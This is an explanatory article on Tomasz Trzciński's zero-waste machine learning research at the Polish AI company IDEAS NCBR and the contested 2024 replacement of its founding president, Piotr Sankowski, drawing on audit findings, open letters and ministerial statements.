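# Tomasz Trzciński at IDEAS NCBR and the 2024 dispute over the institute's leadership

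## IDEAS NCBR and Trzciński's research group

IDEAS NCBR was a Polish state-owned company that did research on artificial intelligence from 2021 until another state company, Akces NCBR, absorbed it in December 2025. Tomasz Trzciński, a professor at Warsaw University of Technology, led its research group in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video. In September 2024 the company's supervisory board chose a new president instead of the founding president, the computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, and scientists protested. The dispute was partly about the company's purpose and who had the right to run it, both of which depended on its founding documents.

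### The company and who controlled it

The National Centre for Research and Development (NCBR), a government agency that finances applied research, owned all the shares in IDEAS NCBR, according to the agency's page about the company. NCBR signed the founding deed on 23 December 2020. A management board with a president took office on 12 March 2021, and Polish Science's *National Center for Research and Development creating AI company* (2021) publicized the company in May. The usual founding date of 2021 is therefore the year work began.

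Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK) describes NCBR's reasons for founding the company in *Organizacja oraz funkcjonowanie Narodowego Centrum Badań i Rozwoju, a także powołanych spółek* (2026), a report on the agency and its subsidiaries. Polish expertise in AI was scattered, and the agency feared that specialists would leave the country. Its usual time-limited project grants would not let knowledge build up in one place. NCBR wanted a national leader in bringing AI to market, and it assumed from the start that the company would need regular injections of public money.

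According to IDEAS NCBR's *Uchwała nr 6 Nadzwyczajnego Zgromadzenia Wspólników* (2021), a shareholder resolution on managers' pay, the company was to carry out research, development and innovation in AI and the digital economy. It was also to train scientists, commercialise results and encourage private investment in research. The same resolution mentions mentoring young researchers to win ERC grants, the European Research Council's competitive awards to individual scientists, which many academics treat as a mark of standing. Training people for ERC grants and selling licences require different staff and timetables, and the founding documents did not clearly rank one aim above the other. In 2022, Sankowski told Mrugal in *Doing PhD at R&D Centre* that the company did both basic and applied research and paid "particular attention" to commercialisation. How much revenue it should have earned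 was later disputed.

The power to appoint the president moved between NCBR and the institute's supervisory board. NCBR held it at first, the board gained it in November 2021, NCBR regained it in September 2022, and the board gained it again on 28 May 2024, months before the contested choice. The board was still not independent of NCBR, which appointed and dismissed its three to five members and could dismiss any member of the management. Under governance rules in force since January 2022, the board also had to agree changes in the management with NCBR before voting on them. Turnover on the board was high. NIK counted 14 members between May 2022 and April 2025, and NCBR had dismissed five of the ten who had left.

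The scientific council had a much weaker position. NCBR, the only shareholder, created it at a shareholders' meeting on 1 July 2021. Its members came from institutions such as MIT, Oxford and Columbia, as IDEAS NCBR (2021) announced when the first research groups started. They gave opinions on research policy, the hiring of group leaders and the groups' results. The list of tasks that IDEAS NCBR published does not include choosing the president. The council's term expired on 1 July 2024 and was not extended.

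The minister for regional development supervised NCBR from August 2022. On 7 March 2024 supervision returned to the minister of science and higher education, under an act of 26 January, and the science minister, Dariusz Wieczorek, appointed Jerzy Małachowski as the agency's acting director the same day, as Poland Insight reported. In February, at the science minister's request, NCBR had already asked its companies not to take on new activities that would cost money. NIK lists this freeze among the reasons why IDEAS NCBR recruited no new doctoral students in 2024.

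Until then the company had grown fast. It employed 25 people at the end of 2021, 78 a year later and 163 at the end of 2023, of whom 120 worked in the research division. Operating costs rose from 2.5 million złoty in 2021 to 29 million in 2023, and scientific publications rose from 12 in 2022 to 49 in 2023. Sankowski said in a June 2024 interview, excerpted by IDEAS NCBR (2024), that the research staff numbered more than 100, including over 40 doctoral candidates.

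### Trzciński before and at IDEAS NCBR

Trzciński earned a master's degree in Barcelona and Turin in 2010 and a doctorate at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in 2014. In between, he worked at Telefónica, Qualcomm and Google. Warsaw University of Technology's *Tomasz Trzciński* also lists a habilitation, the Polish degree above the doctorate, in 2020, and a post at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków from 2020 to 2023. He leads the Computer Vision Lab at the Warsaw university. He is also chief scientist at Tooploox, a technology company, and co-founded a start-up that edits video with machine learning, so he had some commercial experience when he came to IDEAS NCBR.

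Trzciński has worked on efficient computation since early in his career. Several of his first papers, including one from 2012 with "very fast" in its title, concern binary descriptors, which reduce a small patch of an image to a string of bits so that a computer can quickly match it against millions of others.

Trzciński joined IDEAS NCBR in June 2022 as head of its third research group, after Sankowski's group on algorithms and Stefan Dziembowski's on digital currencies and smart contracts. In the announcement by IDEAS NCBR (2022), Trzciński said that he was recruiting team leaders, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, and that he wanted to combine new computer vision algorithms with sustainable technology. Sankowski said in the same announcement that he hoped the researchers' innovations would have direct uses in the Polish economy within a few years.

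In November 2023, Trzciński became director of the new Warsaw unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI research centres. In August 2024 he received the title of professor, which the president of Poland confers and which is separate from a university post. IDEAS NCBR (2024) noted in its congratulations that he was the company's third full professor. The company changed presidents weeks later.

### Zero-waste machine learning

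Trzciński's group worked on what it called zero-waste machine learning, which aimed to reduce the computation a large model needs by reusing what it has already computed, without changing its size. The more common approach is to shrink the model, by removing parameters or by training a smaller model to imitate it. IDEAS NCBR divided the programme into three parts. The first recycles calculations from earlier steps of processing. The second uses whatever partial information is available. For example, if a system already has the information that a photograph was taken on a beach, it can use less computation to identify the objects in it. The third is continual learning, in which a model learns from a stream of new data without losing what it learned before. The group gave practical as well as environmental reasons for the work, since a driverless car or a surgical robot must respond immediately.

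The clearest example of reusing computation is *Zero Time Waste* (Wołczyk, Wójcik et al., 2021), which presented a method that Trzciński developed with six co-authors at the Jagiellonian University a year before he joined IDEAS NCBR. The group later based its programme on this method.

A neural network for images is a stack of layers. The early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, the later ones to shapes and whole objects, and the last one gives a probability for each possible class. Ordinarily every image goes through all the layers, however easy it is to classify. An early-exit network adds small classifiers at several intermediate layers, and each computes class probabilities from the features available at that depth. If the highest probability is above a threshold, the network stops and returns that class; otherwise the image continues through the next layers.

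A network might have 12 layers that each take the same amount of computation, with a small classifier after layer 4. If 60% of images exit there, the average image uses 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.2 layers, or 60% of the full computation, ignoring the classifier itself. If half of the remaining images exit at a second classifier after layer 8, the average falls to 6.4 layers, or about 53%.

Earlier designs such as Shallow-Deep Networks waste computation on images that do not exit early. If the first classifier's prediction is too uncertain, the system discards it and the second classifier starts afresh. But an uncertain prediction still contains information. If it gives 70% to "cat" and 28% to "dog", only 2% is left for everything else. Zero Time Waste keeps this information in two ways.

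First, each classifier receives the raw scores of the previous one through links called cascade connections, along with the features from its own layer, so it can correct an earlier guess instead of making a new one. During training, the later classifier's error signal does not flow back into the earlier one, because that would make the early classifiers adapt to the later ones and become worse at their own predictions. The original network stays frozen, so the exits can be added to a finished model without retraining it.

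Second, the system combines the predictions of all the classifiers reached so far. For a class *c* at the *m*-th exit, the combined probability is

q(c) = b(c) × p₁(c)^w₁ × p₂(c)^w₂ × … × pₘ(c)^wₘ ÷ Z

where p₁ to pₘ are the individual classifiers' probabilities, the weights *w* and the class factor *b* come from training, and *Z* makes the results add up to one. The exit rule then applies to *q*. Since the formula multiplies, one very low probability pulls the whole product down. Take two classes and two equally weighted classifiers, each with a weight of one half. The first gives "airplane" 90%, the second gives it 2%. A plain average would leave "airplane" at 46%, while the multiplied version leaves it at 30%. A single confident mistake is thus less likely to end the computation too soon. The combination costs almost nothing, because the system has already computed every term in it.

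Wołczyk and colleagues compared the method with Shallow-Deep Networks and Patience-Based Early Exit, which stops when several classifiers in a row agree. They used four standard network designs and three collections of small images, trained each combination three times, and averaged the results. For each method, they picked the strictest threshold that kept average computation under 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the original network's, and measured accuracy at that setting. They repeated the comparison with one network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table shows the percentage of images each method classified correctly in two of these tests.

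| Test | Method | 25% of cost | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images), ResNet-56 | Shallow-Deep Networks | 47.1 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 69.0 |
| | Patience-Based Early Exit | 45.2 | 53.5 | 60.1 | 67.0 |
| | Zero Time Waste | 51.3 | 62.1 | 68.4 | 70.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Shallow-Deep Networks | 33.8 | 53.8 | 69.7 | 75.8 |
| | Patience-Based Early Exit | 28.3 | 28.3 | 62.9 | 73.3 |
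| | Zero Time Waste | 34.9 | 54.9 | 70.6 | 76.3 |

The unmodified ResNet-56 network scored 68.4% on CIFAR-100, so the method saved a quarter of the computation there without losing accuracy. With MobileNet, which is already designed to use little computation, it matched the original accuracy with half the computation. These good results did not fully carry over to ImageNet, which is harder. Using a quarter less computation there lowered accuracy by almost six percentage points compared with the full budget, and the lead over Shallow-Deep Networks shrank to about one point. With only a quarter of the computation, accuracy fell sharply on both datasets, whichever method was used.

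The researchers also estimated how much information the older designs lose by taking the images that a given classifier got wrong and counting how many an earlier classifier had got right. For one network with independent classifiers, perfect use of the earlier answers would have removed around 57% of the errors. That figure is an upper limit, since no system can tell in advance which of several conflicting answers to trust, but it shows that later classifiers misclassify some images that earlier ones got right.

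They also tested the method on Atari games, using small networks that choose moves. It saved about 45% of the computation in Q\*bert with no drop in the score, and about 60% in Pong with a slight drop. The method typically fails when an early classifier gives a wrong answer before the later layers can correct it. For example, the early classifiers rely only on edges and colours, so they may label a grey bird with sharp outlines against a blue sky "airplane".

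The programme's claim to "green" AI is plausible, but the paper's experiments did not test it directly. They measured savings in arithmetic operations, which do not depend on the hardware, whereas electricity use depends on both the hardware and how much data moves in and out of memory. A 45% cut in operations therefore need not reduce electricity use by 45%.

A longer version of the paper appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2023, and an overview, "Zero-Waste Machine Learning", followed at a European AI conference in 2024. Both are listed on the Jagiellonian University page *dr hab. Tomasz Trzciński*. By then the work had shifted towards continual learning. Five of the seven 2024 conference papers that Trzciński selected for his university page deal with it, including one on merging separately trained models. Another of the seven, AdaGlimpse, belongs with the work on partial information,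 since the system sees only glimpses of a scene and has to choose where to look next and how closely. Early exits remained in his plans, and a national grant for networks that adjust their computation to the input runs until 2027.

### Three threats, January 2024

On 31 January 2024 Trzciński spoke about the dangers of AI at an information day on Horizon Europe, the European Union's research funding programme. He named three threats, which did not include a machine getting out of control. IDEAS NCBR (2024) published his remarks.

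The first was hype. He argued that if expectations run far ahead of the technology, the public will be disappointed and research funding will dry up. The second was mental laziness, since people may get used to not thinking, much as some Google Maps users can no longer read a map. The third was the belief that AI will eliminate half of today's jobs, which he attributed to media disinformation. He worried that this belief would scare people away from supposedly dying professions such as law and teaching, and he advised anyone with talent and a passion for such work to pursue it regardless.

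These are the concerns of someone who trains researchers and depends on public grants, and some have held up better than others. AI systems have become far more capable since January 2024 and now carry out long pieces of work that they could only help with then. Disappointment with the technology therefore seems less likely to lead to lost funding. The same progress makes it harder to dismiss the forecasts about jobs as disinformation, although it does not prove the figure of one half. The concern about laziness is, if anything, stronger now, because people can hand over much more of their thinking to AI.

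## The 2024 change of president and the researchers' objections

### June to October 2024

Piotr Sankowski's term as president of IDEAS NCBR, a company owned by NCBR, ended in June 2024. On 7 June the science minister, Dariusz Wieczorek, made NCBR's acting director, Jerzy Małachowski, its permanent head, according to Science|Business' *NCBR* (2024). Ten days earlier, the supervisory board had regained the power to appoint the company's president.

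The board opened a competition on 19 July, and two people applied, Sankowski and Grzegorz Borowik. Borowik was a professor at NASK, a state research institute, where he headed a department that applies AI to cybersecurity. The board chose him on 25 September. IDEAS NCBR (2024) announced the result on 30 September, and he took office the next day.

Some accounts confuse these dates. TVP World, the English-language channel of Poland's public broadcaster, dated the replacement to June, when only Sankowski's term had ended. When a Radio Kraków interviewer told the deputy science minister, Maciej Gdula, that the government had dismissed Sankowski, Gdula replied that the term had run out and that Sankowski had entered the competition and lost. Gdula was right that this was not formally a dismissal, but the protest did not depend on its being one. At least one of the open letters explicitly objected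 to the failure to appoint Sankowski for another term.

The government changed course within days. TVP World reported that the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, announced on Thursday, almost certainly 3 October, that he, Wieczorek and Sankowski were discussing how to resolve the dispute. It also reported that Sankowski would head a new research institute. When Gdula spoke to Radio Kraków on the day the academic year opened, he still said only that the ministry would gladly build a new research centre. By the afternoon of Friday 4 October, Poland's IT industry chamber had signed a letter welcoming the institute.

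Wieczorek wanted the institute to be fully operational by 1 January 2025, but Gawkowski did not set up a working group to assess whether it was needed at all until 7 November 2024, under Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Zarządzenie nr 32 Ministra Cyfryzacji* (2024). On 22 July 2025, ten months after choosing Borowik as president of the old company, the board started another competition for the post, which IDEAS NCBR (2025) then advertised.

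The dispute dates from 2024. NCBR itself was at the centre of a scandal over its grants to businesses in early 2023, but there is no sign of a dispute over the management of IDEAS NCBR that year. In October 2023, IDEAS NCBR reported that 18 doctoral students from six universities had joined, and that its scientific council had a new member, Marcin Żukowski, a co-founder of the data company Snowflake.

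### The letters, and Trzciński's silence

By the opening of the academic year, scientists had written four open letters about the change of president, according to the Radio Kraków interviewer. The interviewer had also heard from several scientists that colleagues were collecting signatures for Gdula's removal. Gdula said he had not heard about this.

Holders of ERC grants appealed to the government over Sankowski. *List otwarty laureatów ERC w sprawie Narodowego Centrum Nauki* (2024) is a separate open letter, dated 29 September, from ERC grant holders to the prime minister, Donald Tusk, and to Wieczorek. It concerned money for the National Science Centre, the agency that pays for basic research in Poland, and is not evidence of what its signatories thought about IDEAS NCBR.

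A separate group of AI researchers and enthusiasts wrote to Tusk asking him to explain the personnel changes at the company. The Sobieski Institute, a Warsaw think tank, backed them in *Zarząd IS popiera petycję*, arguing that supporting outstanding Polish AI scientists strengthens the country's international position.

On 3 October Ciemerych-Litwinienko, Dragan and Drobniak (2024) and 38 other scholars wrote to Tusk and Wieczorek. All had received science awards from the weekly magazine *Polityka* or stipends from its earlier programme, "Stay with us!". Most worked far from Sankowski's field of computer science, in subjects such as biology, psychology, economics, history and philosophy. They wrote first about the National Science Centre, for which they wanted another 300 million złoty in 2025. In a shorter part on IDEAS NCBR, they endorsed the ERC holders' appeal and asked the government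 to explain the decision on Sankowski and withdraw it.

The IT chamber, PIIT, took up the matter a day later in its *Stanowisko w sprawie długoterminowej strategii rozwoju kraju oraz transformacji technologicznej kluczowych sektorów* (2024), a letter from its president, Andrzej Dulka, to Gawkowski, Wieczorek and several members of parliament. The government had by then promised the new institute, so PIIT no longer needed to ask for a reversal. It called the outcome constructive and regretted that the problem had arisen.

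Trzciński is not known to have made any public statement about the change of president between September and December 2024, and he did not sign the *Polityka* winners' letter. The nearest thing to evidence of his view is Sankowski's comment to Polish media, reported by TVP World, that "all team leaders" were outraged by the result. Trzciński led a team, but Sankowski was the losing candidate and was describing his colleagues' mood in general. The arguments below come from other people and organisations and may not reflect Trzciński's view.

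### Who should run an AI institute

Sankowski's defenders held that an AI research centre needs a leader who is a highly regarded researcher. According to ERC's *Piotr Sankowski*, he was the first Pole to win four ERC grants: a Starting Grant in 2010, a Consolidator Grant in 2017, and Proof of Concept grants in 2015 and 2023. The Radio Kraków interviewer raised these grants with Gdula, along with Sankowski's place on Stanford University's list of the top 2% of scientists, which is a weaker credential because the list has well over 100,000 names.

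Sankowski's ERC grants were relevant to the job because one of the company's founding tasks was to mentor young researchers to win such grants, and someone who has won them has an obvious advantage as a mentor. His two Proof of Concept grants also suggest that he is not purely a theorist, since the ERC gives them to existing grant holders to find out whether a result has a practical or commercial use.

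Borowik was also a scientist. He held a habilitation and had written or co-written more than a hundred publications and an academic textbook. He had done postdoctoral internships on neural networks in Auckland and on data analysis and the Internet of Things in Las Vegas, and had taken part in a Polish government training programme at Berkeley. IDEAS NCBR also introduced him as an entrepreneur. The objection to him was therefore about his scientific standing relative to others. His published profile mentions no ERC grant, and the number of publications is a poor measure of their influence.

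How much this should have mattered depends on the president's main task. If it is to attract group leaders who could work in Zurich or London, scientific reputation is close to essential, because such people want to know who will judge their work. If it is to sign contracts with companies and control costs, a good manager with a respectable research record may do as well or better. The founding documents included both tasks and did not rank them. PIIT favoured reputation, arguing that breaking with recognised experts makes an institution less credible and less attractive to other top specialists. Its view carries some weight because its members are technology companies, which might have been expected to care more about commercial results.

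### The missing reasons

The protesters' demands included an explanation. The AI researchers asked Tusk for one, the *Polityka* winners asked Tusk and Wieczorek, and PIIT called for transparent decisions in managing research institutions generally.

IDEAS NCBR's announcement stated when the competition opened, who applied and whom the board chose, and it described Borowik's career at some length. It did not give the selection criteria, compare the candidates or assess Sankowski's three and a half years in charge. Gdula did not give the board's reasons either. He told Radio Kraków that the board had "certainly" taken the company's results into account, wording that suggests he was inferring its reasons.

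The science ministry called the procedure competitive and transparent, but this did not address the complaint that the board had not explained its choice. A competition can be open to all and follow its rules without the losing side or the public ever learning why one candidate won. Boards of ordinary companies seldom publish such reasons, and IDEAS NCBR was legally an ordinary limited company. But the public paid for it, only two people had applied, and the board was replacing a founder whose reputation had helped recruit the staff. The board could easily have published a page of reasons. The researchers had the stronger argument on this point, whatever one thinks of the choice itself.

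### Long-term research and yearly results

After the ministry pointed to the company's 2023 losses, many scientists replied that the centre existed for long-term AI research, not for profit, TVP World reported. Users of X attached a similar correction to a post by Gdula that had more than a million views, according to the Radio Kraków interviewer. PIIT argued more broadly that new technologies need goals and plans that last beyond "immediate political interest", and the same leaders for as long as those leaders are carrying out the agreed plan.

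The company's history supports much of this. NCBR had planned on regular public funding, so the plan allowed for a loss in a given year. Most of the researchers had also arrived after 2021, so they had a year or two to turn their work into something a customer might buy.

The argument against judging the company by yearly profit does not rule out every commercial test, though some of its supporters wanted it to. Commercialisation was one of the company's founding tasks, and a board could reasonably ask for signs of progress, such as contracts, licences or firms founded by staff, without demanding a profit.

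### A signal to scientists

The *Polityka* winners wrote that Sankowski's departure was a negative signal to everyone who wanted to pursue a scientific career in Poland. PIIT warned that such episodes undermine trust in state policy and drive talented scientists abroad. NCBR had set up the company partly to keep such scientists in Poland.

The decision could plausibly have discouraged scientists from working in Poland, since someone choosing between Warsaw and a foreign laboratory will ask how long the institution is likely to keep its leadership and plans, and the events of September gave them reason to doubt both. But there is no evidence that it did. Neither letter named a scientist who emigrated or turned down a Polish post because of the decision, though both appeared within ten days of it, too early for such cases to show. Sankowski stayed to lead the new institute. The *Polityka* winners'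 letter tied the future of young researchers chiefly to the National Science Centre's budget, which affects far more people than the presidency of one company.

### The charge of political interference

The objectors suspected that the board had made a political choice. PIIT came close to saying so. It grouped the trouble at IDEAS NCBR with the dismissal of Alicja Bachmatiuk from the Łukasiewicz Research Network, a large group of state institutes, and called the two a worrying sign that research management was moving away from merit.

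Marcelina Zawisza, a left-wing member of parliament, accused the ministry of incompetence, arrogance and a grab for posts in remarks that Radio Kraków read out to Gdula. She added that she had criticised the same habits under the previous government, led by the Law and Justice party. Zawisza had stood for election on the same lists as Gdula, who attributed her criticism to the awkward position of colleagues who wanted to be in the governing coalition's parliamentary group and in opposition at the same time. The science communicator Maciej Kawecki later described the change of management to TVP Info as "forced".

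On 13 September, twelve days before the board's decision, Zawisza and six other members of parliament submitted a question about political appointments in state institutes, according to the digital affairs ministry's reply (Standerski, 2024). They first asked how many directors the ministry had appointed without a competition and without consulting the institutes' scientific councils. IDEAS NCBR fits that pattern only in part, because it held a competition, although its scientific council had no formal say in the choice of president.

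The main support for the charge is the institute's governance structure and the timing of the change. A science minister who wanted a different president could get one, because the minister appointed the head of NCBR, and NCBR controlled who sat on the supervisory board. The minister had supervised NCBR only since March 2024, and the founding president lost his post at the first opportunity after that.

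But no document or witness has shown that Wieczorek or anyone else told the board whom to choose. Sankowski's term had expired normally, he was free to compete, and IDEAS NCBR's account of Borowik's career describes academic work and mentions no party post. The government's quick offer of a new institute is also inconclusive. Ministers may never have wanted to be rid of Sankowski, or they may have wanted that and then found the consequences too damaging. The evidence better supports the weaker complaint, that the arrangement left the company open to political influence, than the claim that such influence decided the outcome.

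### Resignations and departures

TVP World reported "mass resignations" at IDEAS NCBR but gave no names or numbers, and it tied them to the mistaken June date. The phrase could cover outside advisers who left the scientific council, employees who quit, and employees who only said they would.

Social media posts claimed that six members of the scientific council had resigned. This remains unconfirmed, and because the council's term had ended on 1 July, its members may have had no seats to resign from by late September. They could still have protested by publicly refusing to work with the new management, though this would not have been a formal resignation. In either case, their departure would not have closed a research group.

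There is no reliable count of employees who left in protest that autumn. Comparing headcounts before and after would mislead, because the spending freeze had already held back the recruitment of doctoral students while Sankowski was president. Sankowski's remark about the team leaders is evidence of anger, but he did not say in it that any of them had handed in notice.

Trzciński does not appear to have left IDEAS NCBR in protest. On 18 December 2024, almost three months after the board's decision, the institute reported on its website that he had become a fellow of ELLIS.

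## The science ministry's defence and the points in dispute

Deputy science minister Maciej Gdula gave most of the ministry's defence in his Radio Kraków interview in early October 2024. He said that IDEAS NCBR, as a limited company, did not go through the scientific evaluation that other Polish research centres undergo. He said NCBR had founded it to bring scientists and business together and put products on the market, not to do basic research. He accepted that it did not exist to make a profit, but he expected it to earn revenue, and he said that in 2023 it had earned 170,000 złoty and lost 29 million. Gdula said he could understand why, given these results, the supervisory board had not wanted Piotr Sankowski back as president.

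This argument has considerable merit. The state was paying almost all of the company's costs, and a minister must supervise public money even when distinguished scientists are spending it. NCBR also had a bad reputation. Gdula mentioned arrests connected with its activities. According to TVP World, the science minister, Dariusz Wieczorek, said audits there had found a lack of transparent procedures and clear criteria, as well as problems with choosing experts. However, he was speaking of the agency, not Sankowski's company. Gdula also denied that AI research was in any danger, saying that Sankowski had a post at the University of Warsaw and that several other centres worked in the field.

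Gdula's complaint that the company was very hard to control is weaker. As the only shareholder, NCBR had the right to inspect it, but NIK, the state audit office, found that NCBR never did so between 2021 and 2023. The company's legal form did not cause this neglect by its owner. Gdula was not responsible for it either, since a different government was in power for nearly all of that time.

### What the company was for

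Each side can quote the founding deed. It mentions setting up spin-out companies, alongside research, training and commercialisation, which supports Gdula's case. But it also provides that most of the company's activity should be "non-economic". EU state-aid rules use that term for work such as independent research and training, which governments may fund without being accused of subsidising a competitor.

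NCBR's original 2020 plan for the company is more specific, and it mostly supports Gdula. Only a fifth of the research groups were to do basic research. The company was to work on technologies that might become important within three to five years. NIK lists the targets for the first five years: at least two licences, five start-ups, two joint research groups with industry, and 25 documented cases in which the company's work had affected the Polish economy. The plan also lists as a strength that the results of projects would not go unused.

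In July 2023 NCBR rewrote the plan, dropping those targets and the limit on basic research. Only two of the 26 new operational targets measured commercial results. They required the company to put three of its AI systems into use and obtain 3 million złoty from licences or spin-outs by the end of 2028. That sum was 0.7% of the 428 million złoty of public money that NCBR intended to invest. NCBR acknowledged in the new plan that the company was closer to a research institute than to a research and development centre. So researchers who answered Gdula in 2024 that the centre existed for long-term research were describing it fairly accurately under the revised plan, though not as NCBR had originally set it up.

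NIK agreed with Gdula on the law. It read the act on NCBR as allowing the agency's companies only to commercialise research, apply it or finance applied work, so even the training of scientists has to serve those ends. Polish universities already do basic research with no application in view, and NIK expected something different from NCBR.

Wieczorek's own appointee as head of NCBR, Jerzy Małachowski, made the case for the researchers' view. He told the auditors that the company had concentrated on basic research, which takes 20 to 25 years to reach the market. He argued that its effectiveness should therefore be measured by the scientists it trained, its publications and conferences, and its joint projects with business. Sankowski's defenders had said much the same. NIK replied that NCBR itself had planned for results within five years, and that if the company had done only basic research,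 it had not started on most of its founding tasks.

NIK's argument about the founding purpose is stronger, but its criticism falls mainly on NCBR, which set the targets. A president who follows the plan adopted by the institute's owner is not obviously failing, although Sankowski did take part in the NCBR council's discussion of the new plan before the council approved it.

### The losses and the missing revenue

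Some accounts give the ministry's figure for the 2023 loss as 28 million złoty, and others as 29 million. Both refer to the same loss of 28.98 million, which is 28 million with the decimals dropped and 29 million when rounded. The table gives NIK's figures for the company's first four years.

| Year | Operating costs (million złoty) | Costs as a share of the final budget | Loss (million złoty) |
|---|---|---|---|
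| 2021 | 2.5 | 56% | 2.6 |
| 2022 | 10.6 | 71% | 9.9 |
| 2023 | 29.0 | 87% | 29.0 |
| 2024 | 35.0 | 83% | 34.9 |

The loss is close to the company's costs because NCBR funded IDEAS NCBR by putting in capital as its owner, rather than by giving it a yearly grant or buying research from it. By June 2025 it had put in 85 million złoty, 50 million as share capital and 35 million as reserves. In a company's accounts, capital from an owner is not income, but the salaries and computers it pays for are costs, so a company funded this way with almost no sales will report a loss about as large as its spending. Had NCBR paid the same 29 million as a grant towards running costs, the company would have booked it as income and roughly broken even, with the same staff doing the same work at the same cost to the taxpayer.

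NCBR knew this when it drew up the 2023 plan, in which it assumed losses of 40 to 81 million złoty a year until 2028. The actual losses in 2023 and 2024 were below that range, and the company spent less than its budget every year. The loss Gdula cited shows what the company cost and is not evidence of bad management.

The revenue is a more serious matter. In the 2020 plan, NCBR expected yearly income from commercialisation and other business to grow from 100,000 złoty in 2022 to 3.6 million in 2025. Since the plan allowed for a slow start, revenue of 170,000 złoty in 2023 was low but not scandalous. But by the end of 2024 the company had produced about 130 scientific papers and, according to NIK, had still not commercialised anything.

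IDEAS NCBR did better with grants, though not as well as its admirers believed. The Radio Kraków interviewer had heard that the team had won more grants than anyone in history. By the end of 2024 the company had received 7.6 million złoty from sources other than NCBR, 87% of its target. It had submitted 47 applications for a total of 161 million złoty. Funders had rejected 26 of them, which accounted for nine-tenths of the amount requested. The largest rejected application, to a Horizon Europe programme, was for 57 million. Little of the 7.6 million appears in the annual results, perhaps because companies often receive money for multi-year grants before they can count it as income.

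The ministry bears some of the blame for 2024. The company had planned to start work that year on the three systems it was supposed to put into use, but it stopped, at first because of a lack of money and the spending freeze the minister had requested. The freeze cannot explain 2023, because it had not yet begun.

NCBR's audit of the company, finished in April 2024, supports the ministry's case more than the loss does. The auditors found little progress towards stable long-term funding. They warned that commercialisation might cost several times what it brought in, and wanted the company to present a plan for earning more. The audit was finished three months before the competition opened, so officials did not invent the concern about revenue after scientists began to protest.

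Gdula also repeated press reports that the company had rented a studio flat in Warsaw for 10,000 złoty and that people linked to the Republican Party, a small right-wing party, had the use of it. He said he did not want to accuse anyone and that the ministry would check. The April audit had already covered what appears to be the same matter. IDEAS NCBR had billed a former director of NCBR 22,000 złoty for using a flat between November 2022 and February 2023, and later sued for the money. Neither the audit nor NIK's account of it connects the flat with Sankowski or Trzciński.

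### How the board chose

The ministry called the competition competitive and transparent. It was competitive in that two qualified people applied, but NIK's findings make the claim of transparency hard to defend.

The supervisory board approved the selection criteria on 18 July 2024 and published them the next day. On 9 September it settled the questions for the candidates and the method of assessment. Topics included each candidate's vision for the company and experience of leading a team and changing an organisation. The board's chair at the time later testified to NIK that Małachowski had seen the questions beforehand and altered some of them. The chair wanted the board to record points for each answer to make the assessment more objective. He resigned on 23 September, two days before the decision.

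On 25 September the board voted in secret on two resolutions, one for each candidate, and Grzegorz Borowik got the majority he needed. The official record lacks the assessment of the candidates that NCBR's governance rules required, and it gives no points, ranking or reasons. Nobody minuted or recorded the interviews. Małachowski told the auditors that every member had voted based on their own scores and that NCBR had found nothing wrong with the procedure. NIK concluded that leaving the scores out had made the process less transparent.

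Asking for candidates to be scored was not unusual. When IDEAS NCBR (2025) advertised another seat on its management board in March 2025, it said the supervisory board would choose the best candidate by score. The same rules gave the board wide discretion, since it could end the procedure at any time without giving a reason. The ministry inspected some competitions in the autumn of 2024, but MNiSW's *Sprawozdanie z kontroli w Narodowym Centrum Badań i Rozwoju* (2024) concerns the choice of NCBR's own deputy directors and has no bearing on the contest between Sankowski and Borowik.

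The most damaging finding is that NCBR was warned before the vote. On 20 September it received emails from six of the company's 11 research leaders and five of the eight members of its scientific council, who wrote that they saw no way of continuing to work with the company if the board chose the other candidate over Sankowski. Nobody asked the candidates how they would keep the research leaders. Małachowski later objected that the covering letter was an unsigned Word document and the emails were untidy scans. NIK answered that the emails had come from the scientists' own addresses and that NCBR could have checked them before the vote.

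As the company's owner, NCBR did not have to appoint the person the staff preferred, and giving in to a threat of resignation would have given six people a veto. But it should have had replacements ready before it refused, and it had none. Between 2 October 2024 and 28 February 2025 all the research leaders stopped working with the company, which NIK attributes to the change of president. Trzciński led one of the groups, so he was presumably among them. However, NIK names none of the leaders and does not say whether he was one of the six who had written in September. It also does not distinguish those who left in protest from those attracted by the new institute that the government had promised.

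### Interference or an owner's choice

The board members' score sheets, if they still exist, would be the most obvious evidence for telling political interference from an ordinary decision by an owner. If most members had scored Borowik higher on the criteria they had published in July, the suspicion of interference would be much weaker. A message from the ministry to NCBR or the board naming a preferred candidate would strengthen it, as would proof that Małachowski had changed the questions to suit one of the two. The chair's reason for resigning would also help, but NIK, which took his testimony, doesn't give one, and his departure may have had nothing to do with the candidates.

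Without these, one can only check the ministry's explanation against what NCBR did before and afterwards. The April audit fits it well, since an owner worried about income might reasonably want a new president. Later events fit it less well. In December 2024 the company, by then under Borowik, adopted a commercialisation strategy with no new targets. And if Małachowski thought the company should be judged by its papers and trained scientists, it is hard to see why low revenue counted so heavily against Sankowski, under whom the company had published dozens of papers and taken on dozens of doctoral students.

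Still, nothing in NIK's account shows a minister or a party telling the board how to vote. The auditors' complaint about NCBR was almost the opposite of the protesters', since they thought the agency had steered too little and should have stepped in to protect the research before the board made its choice. NIK was examining supervision and spending, so the absence of a finding on political interference does not clear anyone. But it did question the people involved and review the competition's records, and its account adds no support for the charge of interference.

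### Borowik's dismissal

Borowik held the post for less than eight months. NIK reports that he was dismissed and that the chair of the supervisory board stood in for him from 27 May 2025. It does not give a reason or specify whether NCBR or the board formally made the decision. NCBR was responsible in either case, given its powers over the management.

The most likely reason is that the job had changed. On 31 March the company had set up a team to prepare its merger with Akces NCBR. In the March advertisement for a management board member, IDEAS NCBR asked for experience of restructuring and crisis management, and treated knowledge of AI as a bonus. Borowik told the auditors in April that the company still wanted to do research, coordinated by a smaller team of experts instead of the leaders who had left. This is an inference from the timing, and NCBR may have had other reasons.

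Borowik's dismissal does not prove that the board chose badly in September 2024. A president whose research leaders are all leaving may fail whatever his abilities, and the record loss of 2024 is not a good measure of Borowik's abilities because he ran the company for only the last three months of that year. The dismissal is weak evidence against the theory that the post was a reward for a political favourite, since NCBR let him go so soon. It also makes his appointment look less like part of a considered plan for the company.

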